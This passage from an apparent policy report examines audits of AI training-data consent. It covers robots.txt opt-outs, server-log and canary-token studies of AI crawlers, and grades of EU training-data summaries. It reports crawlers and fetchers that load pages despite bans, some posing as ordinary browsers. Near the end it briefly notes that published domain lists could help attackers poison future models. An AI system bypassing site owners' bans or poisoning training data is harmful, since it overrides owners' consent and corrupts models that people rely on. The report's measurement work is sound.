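There are good reasons to accept it. Owners can change the setting, which Shoptet documents. In December 2025, in a case about an image dataset compiled by the non-profit LAION, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg credited a photographer with a reservation that an image agency had made under licence. An appeal was still pending in October 2026. A crawler cannot tell who chose the contents of a robots.txt file, and Keller and Thomson warn in their draft that a preference there shows only that it came from the server. If developers could ignore every opt-out that the owner might not have written, they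 could ignore almost all of them.

However, most of these owners seem never to have made a decision about the setting. Hardly any owners switch it on where they have to do so themselves, so it is unlikely that 60% of Shoptet's customers would have done so unprompted. Many may not know that the setting exists. Site owners also often do not hold the rights to what they publish. For instance, a shop may use a manufacturer's photographs.

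An audit of developers tests whether they followed a site's declaration, so it should count default opt-outs such as Shoptet's, which are sound evidence of what the site declares. It should count them separately because they are poor evidence of what the site's owner wants. European privacy law rejects pre-ticked boxes, but the comparison with Shoptet is weak. That rule stops a company from giving up a visitor's protection on the visitor's behalf, whereas Shoptet's default keeps a protection in place.

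Counting defaults separately could change an audit's verdict. Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 Czech sites in a developer's dataset, all with an opt-out in force when the crawler fetched them. If they resemble Lawenda's list, about 780 of the opt-outs are defaults. The developer has overridden 1,000 signals, but at most about 220 would still count if a court rejects defaults. The 780 defaults are also not independent tests, because they share essentially one line of text. A developer whose software does not read Content Signals would fail on all of them.

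Auditors would make further errors if they treated every signal as a refusal addressed to everyone. A site that bars only GPTBot has not refused Google. Auditors also need a dated copy of each file, because a Shoptet shop that a crawler fetched in July 2026 probably had no Content Signals line to obey at the time. Even a complete survey of files will miss blocks that stop a crawler before it reaches the site, because these leave no trace in robots.txt. Cloudflare announced that it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for domains joining from 15 September 2026. Chowdhury notes that more than a fifth of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network.

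## Server-log experiments on AI crawlers

A robots.txt file sets out a site owner's requests to crawlers, and the site's server log records what they then fetch. Researchers conduct consent audits by visiting other people's sites, but they audit crawlers by posting a rule on a site they own and waiting for crawlers to visit. They can then compare the log with both the site's ban and the crawler operator's promise to follow it. OpenAI, for example, tells advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt and stop immediately when a site disallows access.

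### What a log line proves

In March 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, set up a web server to test ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when someone using ChatGPT asks for it. Their robots.txt file allowed it everywhere except in one directory. They then told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory, and the server wrote two log lines within the same second. The second line held these fields:

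| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| IP address | 40.84.221.238 |
| time | 28 March 2025, 21:25:57 |
| request | `GET /better/index.html` |
| status | 200, meaning that the server delivered the page |
| size | 1,626 bytes |
| user agent | a browser-like text that includes `ChatGPT-User/1.0` |

The first log line recorded a successful request for robots.txt from the same address, so ChatGPT-User had received the ban before it fetched the banned page.

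Some of these fields are more reliable than others. The server records the time, the request and the status. A visitor can hardly fake the IP address, because the server's reply has to reach the machine that asked. But the user agent is text the visitor chooses, so anyone can claim to be GPTBot. An auditor can catch many impostors by comparing the address with the real operator's published list, if there is one. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024, extended in 2025) lists 21 AI crawlers, and the operators of nine published their addresses. Anthropic, Perplexity and ByteDance did not, so for crawlers like theirs the researchers had to check whether other people had reported the same name from neighbouring addresses.

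A server log records which IP address received which page and when, but not what the crawler's operator did with the text afterwards.

A missing log entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one, because a protection service such as Cloudflare may block a crawler before its request reaches the server. Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites refused requests that carried the names of Anthropic's crawlers. Only 35 of those sites also restricted these crawlers in robots.txt. Blocking may explain why a crawler fetches nothing from such a site, so test sites have to let the crawlers through.

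### One site, four versions of the file

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, using their university's web logs. They observed 36 sites for 40 days and recorded 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one site, they also posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, including partial bans and a full ban. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a later log study, summarizes their result as showing that compliance depends on the bot and the directive.

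Their measure is a compliance ratio for each crawler:

*R* = requests that the file permits / all requests

Under a full ban, a crawler may fetch only robots.txt. The ratio is the share of a crawler's requests that go to that file, so a crawler that makes 50 requests, two for robots.txt and 48 for pages, scores 2/50 = 0.04. Apple, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to obey robots.txt. Under the full ban, Apple's crawler, Applebot, scored 0.04, and PerplexityBot, which collects pages for Perplexity's AI search engine, scored 0.20. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 1.00, meaning they requested only robots.txt.

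In general, however, bots were less likely to comply with stricter directives. A crawler's score can fall under a stricter file even if its behaviour stays the same. By the formula above, a crawler that ignores the file scores well if a partial ban covers few of the pages it requests, but close to zero under a full ban.

The low scores look damning, but the ratio can mislead because an obedient crawler makes so few requests. Crawlers keep a copy of robots.txt and do not read it again before every page. Suppose a crawler works from the previous day's copy when the ban begins and fetches 300 pages. It then learns of the ban, and for the remaining 13 days it requests only robots.txt, once a day. Its ratio is

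13 / (300 + 13) ≈ 0.04

This crawler obeyed on 13 days out of 14 and scored the same as Applebot. Nothing shows that Applebot behaved this way, but the ratio alone cannot rule it out. Impostors can also produce a ratio of 0.04, for example if the real crawler requests robots.txt 13 times and someone using its name requests 300 pages.

High scores can also mislead. A crawler that visits once and fetches only the file scores 1.00, although it might have fetched nothing more even without a ban. A high score is better evidence of compliance if the crawler fetched many pages in the weeks before the ban and stopped afterwards. All the results on the four versions also come from a single site, and because the versions ran one after another, a change in a crawler's schedule could be mistaken for a response to the file.

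An auditor could avoid the caching problem by matching each page request with that crawler's last read of robots.txt. A banned fetch would count as a breach only if the crawler had already received the ban or had gone longer than about a day without checking. The two log lines recorded by Cui and colleagues meet this test, so for that one visit they are stronger evidence than a ratio based on hundreds of requests.

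### Why a second study found more obedience

Liu and colleagues created two small websites and left them online from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers with a single rule, and the other's banned each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and fetched pages anyway, but the researchers had found no promise from ByteDance to obey it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. Nobody had asked ChatGPT to visit, and the researchers could not explain why it did.

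| Crawler | Operator promised to obey | Ratio under a full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Behaviour on two banned sites (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | yes | 1.00 | obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | yes | 1.00 | obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | yes | 0.20 | did not come |
| Applebot | yes | 0.04 | obeyed |

The two studies agree on GPTBot and ClaudeBot and disagree only on Applebot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti correctly cite both as showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed, but they leave out Apple and Perplexity.

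Differences in study design could explain the conflicting results on Applebot. The ban was in place on the new sites from the start, so no crawler could hold an older, more permissive copy of the file. Liu and colleagues also checked IP addresses, which removes most requests that falsely claim to come from a crawler, and they gave each crawler a verdict instead of a ratio. However, their sites had little that would prompt a crawler to return. Apple publishes Applebot's IP addresses, so the owner of a large site with complete logs could settle the question.

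Two sites are also too few to show that a crawler always obeys bans. If a crawler ignored bans on a share *p* of all sites, the chance that it would obey on both of two randomly chosen sites is (1 − *p*)². A crawler that ignored bans on half of all sites would still have a 25% chance of obeying on both. The evidence that GPTBot and ClaudeBot obey is stronger because two independent teams, using different sites and methods, reached the same result.

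### Pages fetched because a user asked

Crawlers that collect training data visit sites on their own schedule, while an assistant's fetcher loads a page because a person has just asked a question. Liu and colleagues tested these fetchers by asking chatbots to open their banned sites. In November 2024, the built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and did not load the banned pages. Four months later, Cui and colleagues saw ChatGPT-User read the file and load banned pages anyway. OpenAI may have changed the software in between, or the fetcher may have obeyed bans on whole sites but mishandled a ban on one directory.

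In March 2025, OpenAI said in its documentation that site owners could control ChatGPT-User through robots.txt. It removed that commitment in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now states that because a user initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". The two log lines that contradicted the earlier promise would be consistent with today's documentation, even though the site owner's wishes are unchanged. An auditor of crawlers therefore needs dated copies of both the operators' promises and the sites' robots.txt files.

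Operators now disagree about whether robots.txt covers such visits. Perplexity takes OpenAI's position, and Google states in its documentation that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) compares these positions with traffic data from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licences. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached addresses the sites had barred. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot (from the search company You.com) each did so on nearly half of the European sites that banned them by name.

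TollBit counts every request to a barred address as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised. This is a reasonable measure of whether site owners get what they ask for, but not of whether operators break their promises. It also favours little-known fetchers, because fewer sites bar them. Only 9% of European sites barred Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so a low count for it in Europe would be weak evidence about its behaviour. TollBit earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough, so readers have reason to want to see its raw counts.

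Site owners can now get similar counts for their own sites. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that lists each crawler requesting a barred path, along with its operator, the rule it broke and the number of violations. Unless the owner separates them, the total combines violations by training crawlers with those by fetchers whose operators never promised to obey robots.txt.

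Some apps that outside developers offer in ChatGPT's store load web pages with the developer's own software, not OpenAI's. Liu and colleagues tested the 5,000 most popular apps and identified 23 separate fetchers behind them. One read robots.txt and obeyed it, one tried to read the file but had a bug, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it. Barring ChatGPT-User from a site has no effect on any of these fetchers.

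Researchers without a site of their own have tried to detect fetches from chatbots' answers alone. In May 2024, Cui and colleagues chose five sites that barred ChatGPT-User and wrote 20 questions about each, covering details such as current prices and film rankings. ChatGPT's average accuracy ranged from 36% for amazon.com to 60% for a security camera retailer. The camera retailer's site barred four AI companies' bots. Perplexity answered 56% of the questions about it correctly, while Cohere and You.com answered none correctly. Cui and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-User had fetched the pages. The correct answers show that current information reached the chatbot, but it could have come from a search engine's copy of the page, and the researchers had no access to the retailers' logs.

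### Linking a visit to an answer

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to connect server-log entries to chatbot answers. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them differently for each visitor. If Googlebot received "New York" as Alice's home town and a visitor using Chrome received "Los Angeles", a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" got its text from the Chrome visitor. These planted details are called canaries, unique texts that reveal where data came from when they reappear.

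The researchers defined a visitor as a combination of user agent and network, and an average site had 592 of them. After two months, in March and April 2026, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 returned planted details. They did not link a chatbot to a visitor based on one detail from one site. One detail would not have been enough, because an invented answer drawn from the smallest set of possible values, which had 4,761 entries, would match some visitor's version about 12% of the time (592/4,761). The chance that two invented answers would both match the same visitor is about 1 in 38,000.

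The tests identified ten declared crawlers, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, which suggests that the method works. They also found two routes to a site's content that its owner would be unlikely to find in the operators' documentation. First, six of the 18 chatbots returned details that the server had given only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. Moonshot AI's Kimi returned details from eight kinds of browser-like visitor, and the researchers infer that it rotates through a list of names. Second, ten chatbots, by the study's count, returned text that the server had given to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Anthropic's use of Brave's search engine was public knowledge, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of text collected by Googlebot was not. The Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, so these chatbots probably obtained Google's search results somehow.

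The researchers then took half of the sites offline and posted a full robots.txt ban on the other half. Twelve of the 18 chatbots continued to return planted details from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped in both cases. Seiden and colleagues caution that this does not prove that anyone broke the ban, because a chatbot can repeat text that it or a search engine stored earlier. Their server also gave returning visitors the same details each time, so a detail that a chatbot repeated after the ban could have been collected before it. Changing the details when the ban began would have distinguished old copies from new visits. Another useful test, which the researchers did not try, would be to ban all crawlers before a site goes online.

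The study probably captured only text that chatbots look up while answering. Two months is a short time for text from a web page to end up in a new model, and the questions included an instruction to search the internet. Seiden and colleagues suggest running the same sites for longer to study training.

### Visitors that give no name

Researchers can calculate a compliance ratio only for requests they can attribute to a named crawler. If a company also runs software that identifies itself as Chrome, the logs don't distinguish its requests from those of human visitors, and the company's declared crawler can still have a perfect ratio.

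In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of bypassing robots.txt by impersonating ordinary users, according to the summary in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Perplexity rejected the accusation, arguing that Cloudflare had mistaken other traffic for Perplexity's and that an assistant that opens a page for a user is not crawling in the usual sense. Neither company is neutral, because Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity's product depends on access to pages.

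Perplexity's two arguments need different kinds of evidence. Planted details could largely establish whose traffic it was. If Perplexity repeats a detail that only one supposed Chrome browser received, the text reached Perplexity from that visitor, although another company may have made the visit on its behalf. The dispute over whether a visit on a user's behalf needs the site's permission can't be settled from logs, because it is about what the rule should be. The 2026 canary tests traced Perplexity's answers to PerplexityBot and Googlebot and to no browser-like visitor. This is weak evidence about whose traffic it was, because the sites were open to everyone when the crawlers first came, so there was no ban to evade.

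Browsing agents make identification harder still, because they operate a real browser, in some cases on the user's own computer. The log then shows a common browser and a home internet connection. Two studies from 2026 tried to recognise them by other traces:

| | Kang and colleagues | Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent* |
|---|---|---|
| compared | six agents, three traditional crawlers, people | seven agents, 56 students |
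| tasks | five small tests, such as finding a button that appears only under the cursor | booking a flight, shopping, posting in a forum |
| traces used | timing, encryption settings, request headers, mouse and keyboard | browser settings, typing, scrolling, mouse |
| result | every visitor type identified correctly | all seven agents detected |

Behaviour on the page was very useful for identifying agents. In the study by Wang and colleagues, some agents pasted whole texts instead of typing letter by letter as people do, or jumped straight to a button without moving the cursor across the page. Browser settings helped less because several agents share the same browser. Cloudflare's detection, tested on the same agents, blocked one of the seven. Kang and colleagues found that the agents built on Claude and Gemini sent almost identical network traffic and differed mainly in how they used the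 mouse and keyboard.

Perfect accuracy on a test site will not carry over to the open web. The researchers knew which agents were coming and had examples of each, whereas a public site also receives agents that no classifier has been trained on. Early identification is also weaker. After three requests, the classifier of Kang and colleagues scored only slightly above 60% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. Recording mouse movements requires a script on the page, which a simple crawler never runs, so identifying crawlers that collect text in bulk would have to rely mostly on timing and network traces.

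These methods identify the software that visited a site, but not who was using it. A site owner who learns that a visitor was an agent built on Claude can't tell from this whether it was comparing prices for a customer or copying the catalogue for a company.

### From a fetch to a training run

The purpose of a bot's visit matters most when an auditor wants to draw conclusions about training. Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI bot, and a visit from each kind provides different evidence about training.

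| Purpose | Example | What a fetch says about training |
|---|---|---|
| collecting training data | GPTBot | the operator may train on the page, though it may also filter it out |
| building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | little, unless the operator reuses the copy |
| answering a user's question | ChatGPT-User | little, unless the operator trains on the conversation |
| carrying out a task in a browser | Claude for Chrome | little, and the log may show only a normal browser |

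The exceptions in the last column could occur in practice. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. On such a site, a log that shows only the search crawler does not rule out training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe another route. If a site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, a user can ask ChatGPT about an article, and the text becomes part of a conversation on which the company may later train. Liu and colleagues add that a site owner can neither enforce nor verify a company's statement that it keeps search copies out of training.

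For some companies, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether a page was fetched for training or for another purpose. Meta documents a separate user agent for its assistant, but Liu and colleagues never saw it, and the assistant arrived under the same names as Meta's training crawler. `Google-Extended` and Apple's equivalent, `Applebot-Extended`, are not crawlers, so they don't appear in logs. Googlebot fetches the same pages for search whether or not the owner has refused training, so the log is the same either way. Chowdhury reports that bots with mixed purposes make more than a third of classified crawler requests.

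Researchers can at least separate requests by purpose when the user-agent names distinguish them. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* does this for one site, matching verified ChatGPT-User fetches by page and day with earlier visits from index crawlers and later visits from people the assistant sent to the page. A study that combined all these requests as "AI traffic" could report a rise in training crawls when only user questions had increased.

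The opposite inference, that content was not used for training because the crawler did not fetch it, is just as weak. Suppose a newspaper bars GPTBot, and for a year GPTBot requests nothing from it except robots.txt. OpenAI has honored the block, but the newspaper's articles may still be in Common Crawl's archive, in a dataset that OpenAI has bought, or on other sites that quoted them. OAI-SearchBot may also have copied every page for search. OpenAI's documentation says that barring GPTBot signals that a site's content should not be used to train its foundation models. That is a wider promise than not crawling the site with GPTBot, and the newspaper can confirm only the narrower promise from its log.

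## Reviews of published training-data documentation

OpenAI's statement about GPTBot covers training as well as crawling, but only OpenAI knows what it trained its models on. Outsiders have to start from what developers publish. Since August 2025, EU law has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Researchers have graded dozens of these summaries for completeness and clarity, but without access to the training data.

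### What the EU template requires

Every provider must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The obligation covers all stages of training and applies to open-source models. The provider first identifies itself and the model, gives the amount of data in one of three broad ranges, and describes the languages covered. It then reports on each data source separately.

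| Part of the form | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| public datasets | the name of each large dataset and a link to it | the names of smaller ones |
| licensed datasets | whether it has any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | the licensors and the works |
| other private datasets | names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | names that are not public |
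| its own crawls | crawler names, purposes and behaviour, months of collection, kinds of site, leading domains | smaller domains and individual pages |
| user data | whether it trained on users' data, and from which of its services | the amount |
| synthetic data | the names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | the generated data |
| opt-outs | the measures it took and the protocols it honored | how much text it removed |

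A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type that the provider used, measured after filtering. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text must name every public text dataset larger than 300 billion tokens. The Commission gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset. This suggests that a provider should name the particular release it used, although the form has no separate field for the release.

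The most demanding field requires the provider to rank the domains it crawled and trained on by the amount of content it took from each, and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A footnote in the notice omits "whichever is lower", but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms it. If a crawler collected text from 2 million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 of them and a small company 1,000.

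Because large sites supply much of the web's text, the top 10% of domains would probably account for most of what a crawler collected. A small site would rarely be on the list, so its owner couldn't tell from its absence whether it had been crawled. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains.

The rule also leaves Common Crawl's domains off the list, however much of the training text its archives supply, because the archives count as public datasets. If a provider names the release it used, anyone can look up the domains in it. Otherwise, site owners can't tell which version of their pages the provider had.

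In its form, the Commission asks for a list of domains, gives "example.com" as a model entry and suggests a downloadable file. A provider might defend submitting a description instead by citing the Commission's notice, which also calls the list a summary in "narrative form", but the instructions in the form make that argument weak.

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of a new model's training data when they launch it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained the power to enforce the rule a year later. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but does not check whether a provider used particular works. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the digital policy organisation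 Open Future, warns that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to benefit from the later deadline. Authors' groups also wanted more detail. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the summary template as a retreat from its original purpose, copyright enforcement.

### What four developers wrote

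OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in Europe. In the field for large public datasets, OpenAI writes only that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl", without naming a release. It lists kinds of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", instead of domains.

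OpenAI gives the crawl period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names GPTBot as the only crawler. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023, so GPTBot cannot have collected the earliest pages. Another organisation may have collected them, or the dates may refer to when the pages were written, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

The entries on user data are also easy to misread. OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" to whether it used data from its other services, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers can be true if the first question covers only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used data from ChatGPT.

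OpenAI writes that it also applies robots.txt signals for GPTBot to public web datasets, where those signals are available. If it does so thoroughly, a newspaper that bars GPTBot also keeps OpenAI from training on copies of its articles in Common Crawl. But OpenAI does not state whether it uses the robots.txt file from the day of the crawl or a later one. An auditor needs to know this to decide which pages should be missing from the training data.

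Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl without specifying a release. It identifies Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. The field for domains lists a few kinds of site and adds that "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net are included", which is true of almost any web crawl. The summary does not name the models that generated the synthetic data. It reports that some training data came from "acquired physical texts" but gives no titles or amounts.

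In the same summary, Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate", but does not explain when that is. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic makes the same promise without the qualification. An auditor would have to choose which version to test. In the server-log experiments, ClaudeBot kept the unqualified promise.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The form requires a list of large public datasets, but Google names none. It writes that they "include data across various sectors", such as education, government, law and research, and uses nearly the same words in the field for domains. For the collection period, Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, but not when crawling began. The document is marked version 1 and dated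 July 2026, although Gemini 3 Pro went on the European market in November 2025.

By contrast, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models, lists 18 large datasets by name, with links. They include FineWeb-2 and Nemotron-CC-v2.1, both filtered from Common Crawl. An auditor can search these datasets for a site's pages, but finding a page does not prove that the institute trained on it, because the institute filtered the data further.

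The Swiss National AI Institute also describes its treatment of opt-outs precisely enough to test. It removed data from a list of sites that barred at least one common AI crawler as of January 2025, and "applied such removals also retroactively in all earlier crawls since 2013". This is stricter than the IETF draft, under which a later change to robots.txt does not affect copies already fetched. However, the institute reused the list for version 1.5, whose data run to April 2026. If a site first barred AI crawlers in late 2025, its older pages may still be in the training data.

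Even this summary has gaps. The institute ticked "Yes" for its own crawlers and for synthetic data, and gave no details of either.

None of these four developers lists the domains it crawled. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had done so by early August and that most of those that used Common Crawl did not specify which release. The lab has not updated this finding to cover later summaries, though OpenAI's September summary is consistent with it.

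### How reviewers grade the summaries

The lab's grades come from a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed from research on software documentation. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. They split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider names its crawlers and whether a reader could identify a crawler from the name. A reviewer scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies it by a weight from 1 to 25. With *s* for the answer and *w* for the weight, a summary's score is

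100 × Σ *ws* / Σ *w*

where the sums leave out questions that don't apply.

Each summary gets two grades. The transparency grade combines the questions on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines those on whether readers can find, open and understand the information. The four questions about the list of domains each have a weight of 25, so a provider that omits the list loses marks in both grades.

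| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
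| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* site, which is updated as new summaries appear. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has a grade above C+. Microsoft's Phi-4 document is a doubtful case. Microsoft did not label it as a summary under the AI Act, but Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because its structure resembled the template.

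Small differences between grades mean little. One reviewer scored each of the first five summaries, and another checked the scores with that reviewer, so no summary had two independent scores. Grades also depend on how the scores are combined. On its site, the AI Accountability Lab sums the weighted points over the whole document, whereas the paper describes averaging the scores of eight sections. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 48.9% for usefulness, a D+, but a plain average of the section scores on that page is 58.9%, which would be a C.

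A low grade also does not prove a breach. Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a provider that met only the legal minimum would lose marks. But the largest gaps in the leading developers' summaries are in compulsory fields. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports a transparency score of 7% for the public datasets section of Google's Gemma 4 summary, which hardly differs from the summary for Gemini 3 Pro.

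The highest grades partly reflect what the developers trained on. According to Pleias' *SYNTH*, the company trained its two small models on its own synthetic dataset, so most questions about web crawling probably did not apply. The image company Bria also scored well, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Apertus is a fairer comparison with the large developers because it was trained on 17 trillion tokens of mostly web text.

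### Summaries found and missing

In the first months after the obligation took effect, the largest developers published no summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the start date, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that both companies described their training data only very briefly, in other documents. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, plus the Phi-4 document. Many more appeared as enforcement approached.

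| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| early August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Both the number of summaries and the number judged missing have doubled. Summaries made up 66% of the combined total in August and 63% in December, so there is no sign that developers are catching up. These percentages are only a rough measure of coverage, since one summary can cover several models. Some of the new summaries also describe older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, for which summaries are not due until August 2027. The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December.

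The list of 46 is preliminary, with at least one wrong inclusion and one omission. It includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Google names that model in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab mentioned Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August, when it criticised Chinese developers for publishing almost nothing, but the model is on neither list. At that time the lab had found only one Chinese summary, from MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have summaries too.

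Some cases depend on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the Commission's rules, two models can share a summary if its content would be identical for both, but the summary must name each model it covers. The AI Accountability Lab could not tell why OpenAI had documented only one, and plans to treat such models as separate.

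### Why a false summary could score well

The reviewers had no training data to compare with the summaries. In their *Methodology* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues assume an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Google wrote almost nothing about Gemma 4's public datasets that could be wrong, so it scored 100% for correctness despite scoring 5% for completeness.

If a developer published a list of 200,000 domains but left out a library of pirated books that it also crawled, the list would receive full marks for being present, readable and easy to open, and the reviewers would assume it was accurate. A developer that openly declined to provide a list would receive no marks. Publishing a false list would still be risky, since a court case could expose it and the AI Office can fine the provider.

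A vague summary carries less risk of that kind. Other evidence is unlikely to contradict Anthropic's sentence about .com, .org and .net. The social media company Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary doesn't indicate whether Anthropic crawled Reddit. An audit needs specific claims, because only these can conflict with other evidence. The completeness grades don't measure accuracy, but they help an auditor by showing which developers have made claims that can be tested. Outsiders can check a few fields, for example by comparing crawler names with server logs, but checking most of them requires records that only the developer holds.

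### California's law and the case for saying less

California's disclosure law, AB 2013 (the Training Data Transparency Act), has been in force since 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes it as requiring a "high-level summary" in twelve categories. For example, developers of generative AI must report how they acquired and cleaned their data and whether it includes copyrighted or private material. The EU template has no such question about the training data as a whole, but it requires much more detail about crawlers and domains.

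OpenAI's California disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr objects that copyright holders cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used their work. An auditor would also find little in it to test, since most large developers could publish the same list.

xAI has challenged the law in federal court. The company makes two constitutional arguments: that disclosure would expose its trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and that the First Amendment bars the state from making it speak. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Meanwhile, xAI has published an EU summary for its model Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI reports using all six types of source in the template and the largest size range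 for text, images, audio and video. This does not undermine its argument in California, because answers this general give away very little.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the choices that distinguish one model from another, such as which data a developer filters out and how it mixes the rest. The Commission accepted this. Under the template, providers can withhold the mix, the names of licensors, and the names of private datasets that are not publicly known. The template's size ranges are so wide that Apertus, with 17 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as GPT-6 Astra.

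The trade-secret argument is weaker for the names of public websites and Common Crawl releases, which competitors can also crawl or download. A competitor could still learn something about a developer's priorities from a ranked list of domains, but the Commission requires only the names, without the amounts. Before the Commission wrote the template, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information in which others have a legitimate interest. The Commission took a similar approach by deciding field by field how much a provider must disclose.

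Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits, because a list of domains would help a publisher decide whether to sue. Orr writes that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to be opaque. Fear of lawsuits is a poor argument against the EU obligation, however, because one stated purpose of the summary required by the AI Act is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

Publishing the list could also create a security risk, because someone who wants to plant harmful text in a future model could use it to choose which sites to tamper with. However, attackers can already guess many of the largest sites, and providers publish the list after they have collected the data. The risk is greater for smaller sites that a developer crawls repeatedly. This might justify withholding the names of some sites, but not withholding which release of Common Crawl a developer used, because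 the contents of a release are fixed.

Another objection is that detailed summaries take too much work. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small teams of researchers and open-source developers have managed it, so well-funded laboratories can too. This is a good answer to the objection about work, but it does not settle the dispute over confidentiality, because the Apertus team had already decided to make its training data public.

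### Contents without reasons

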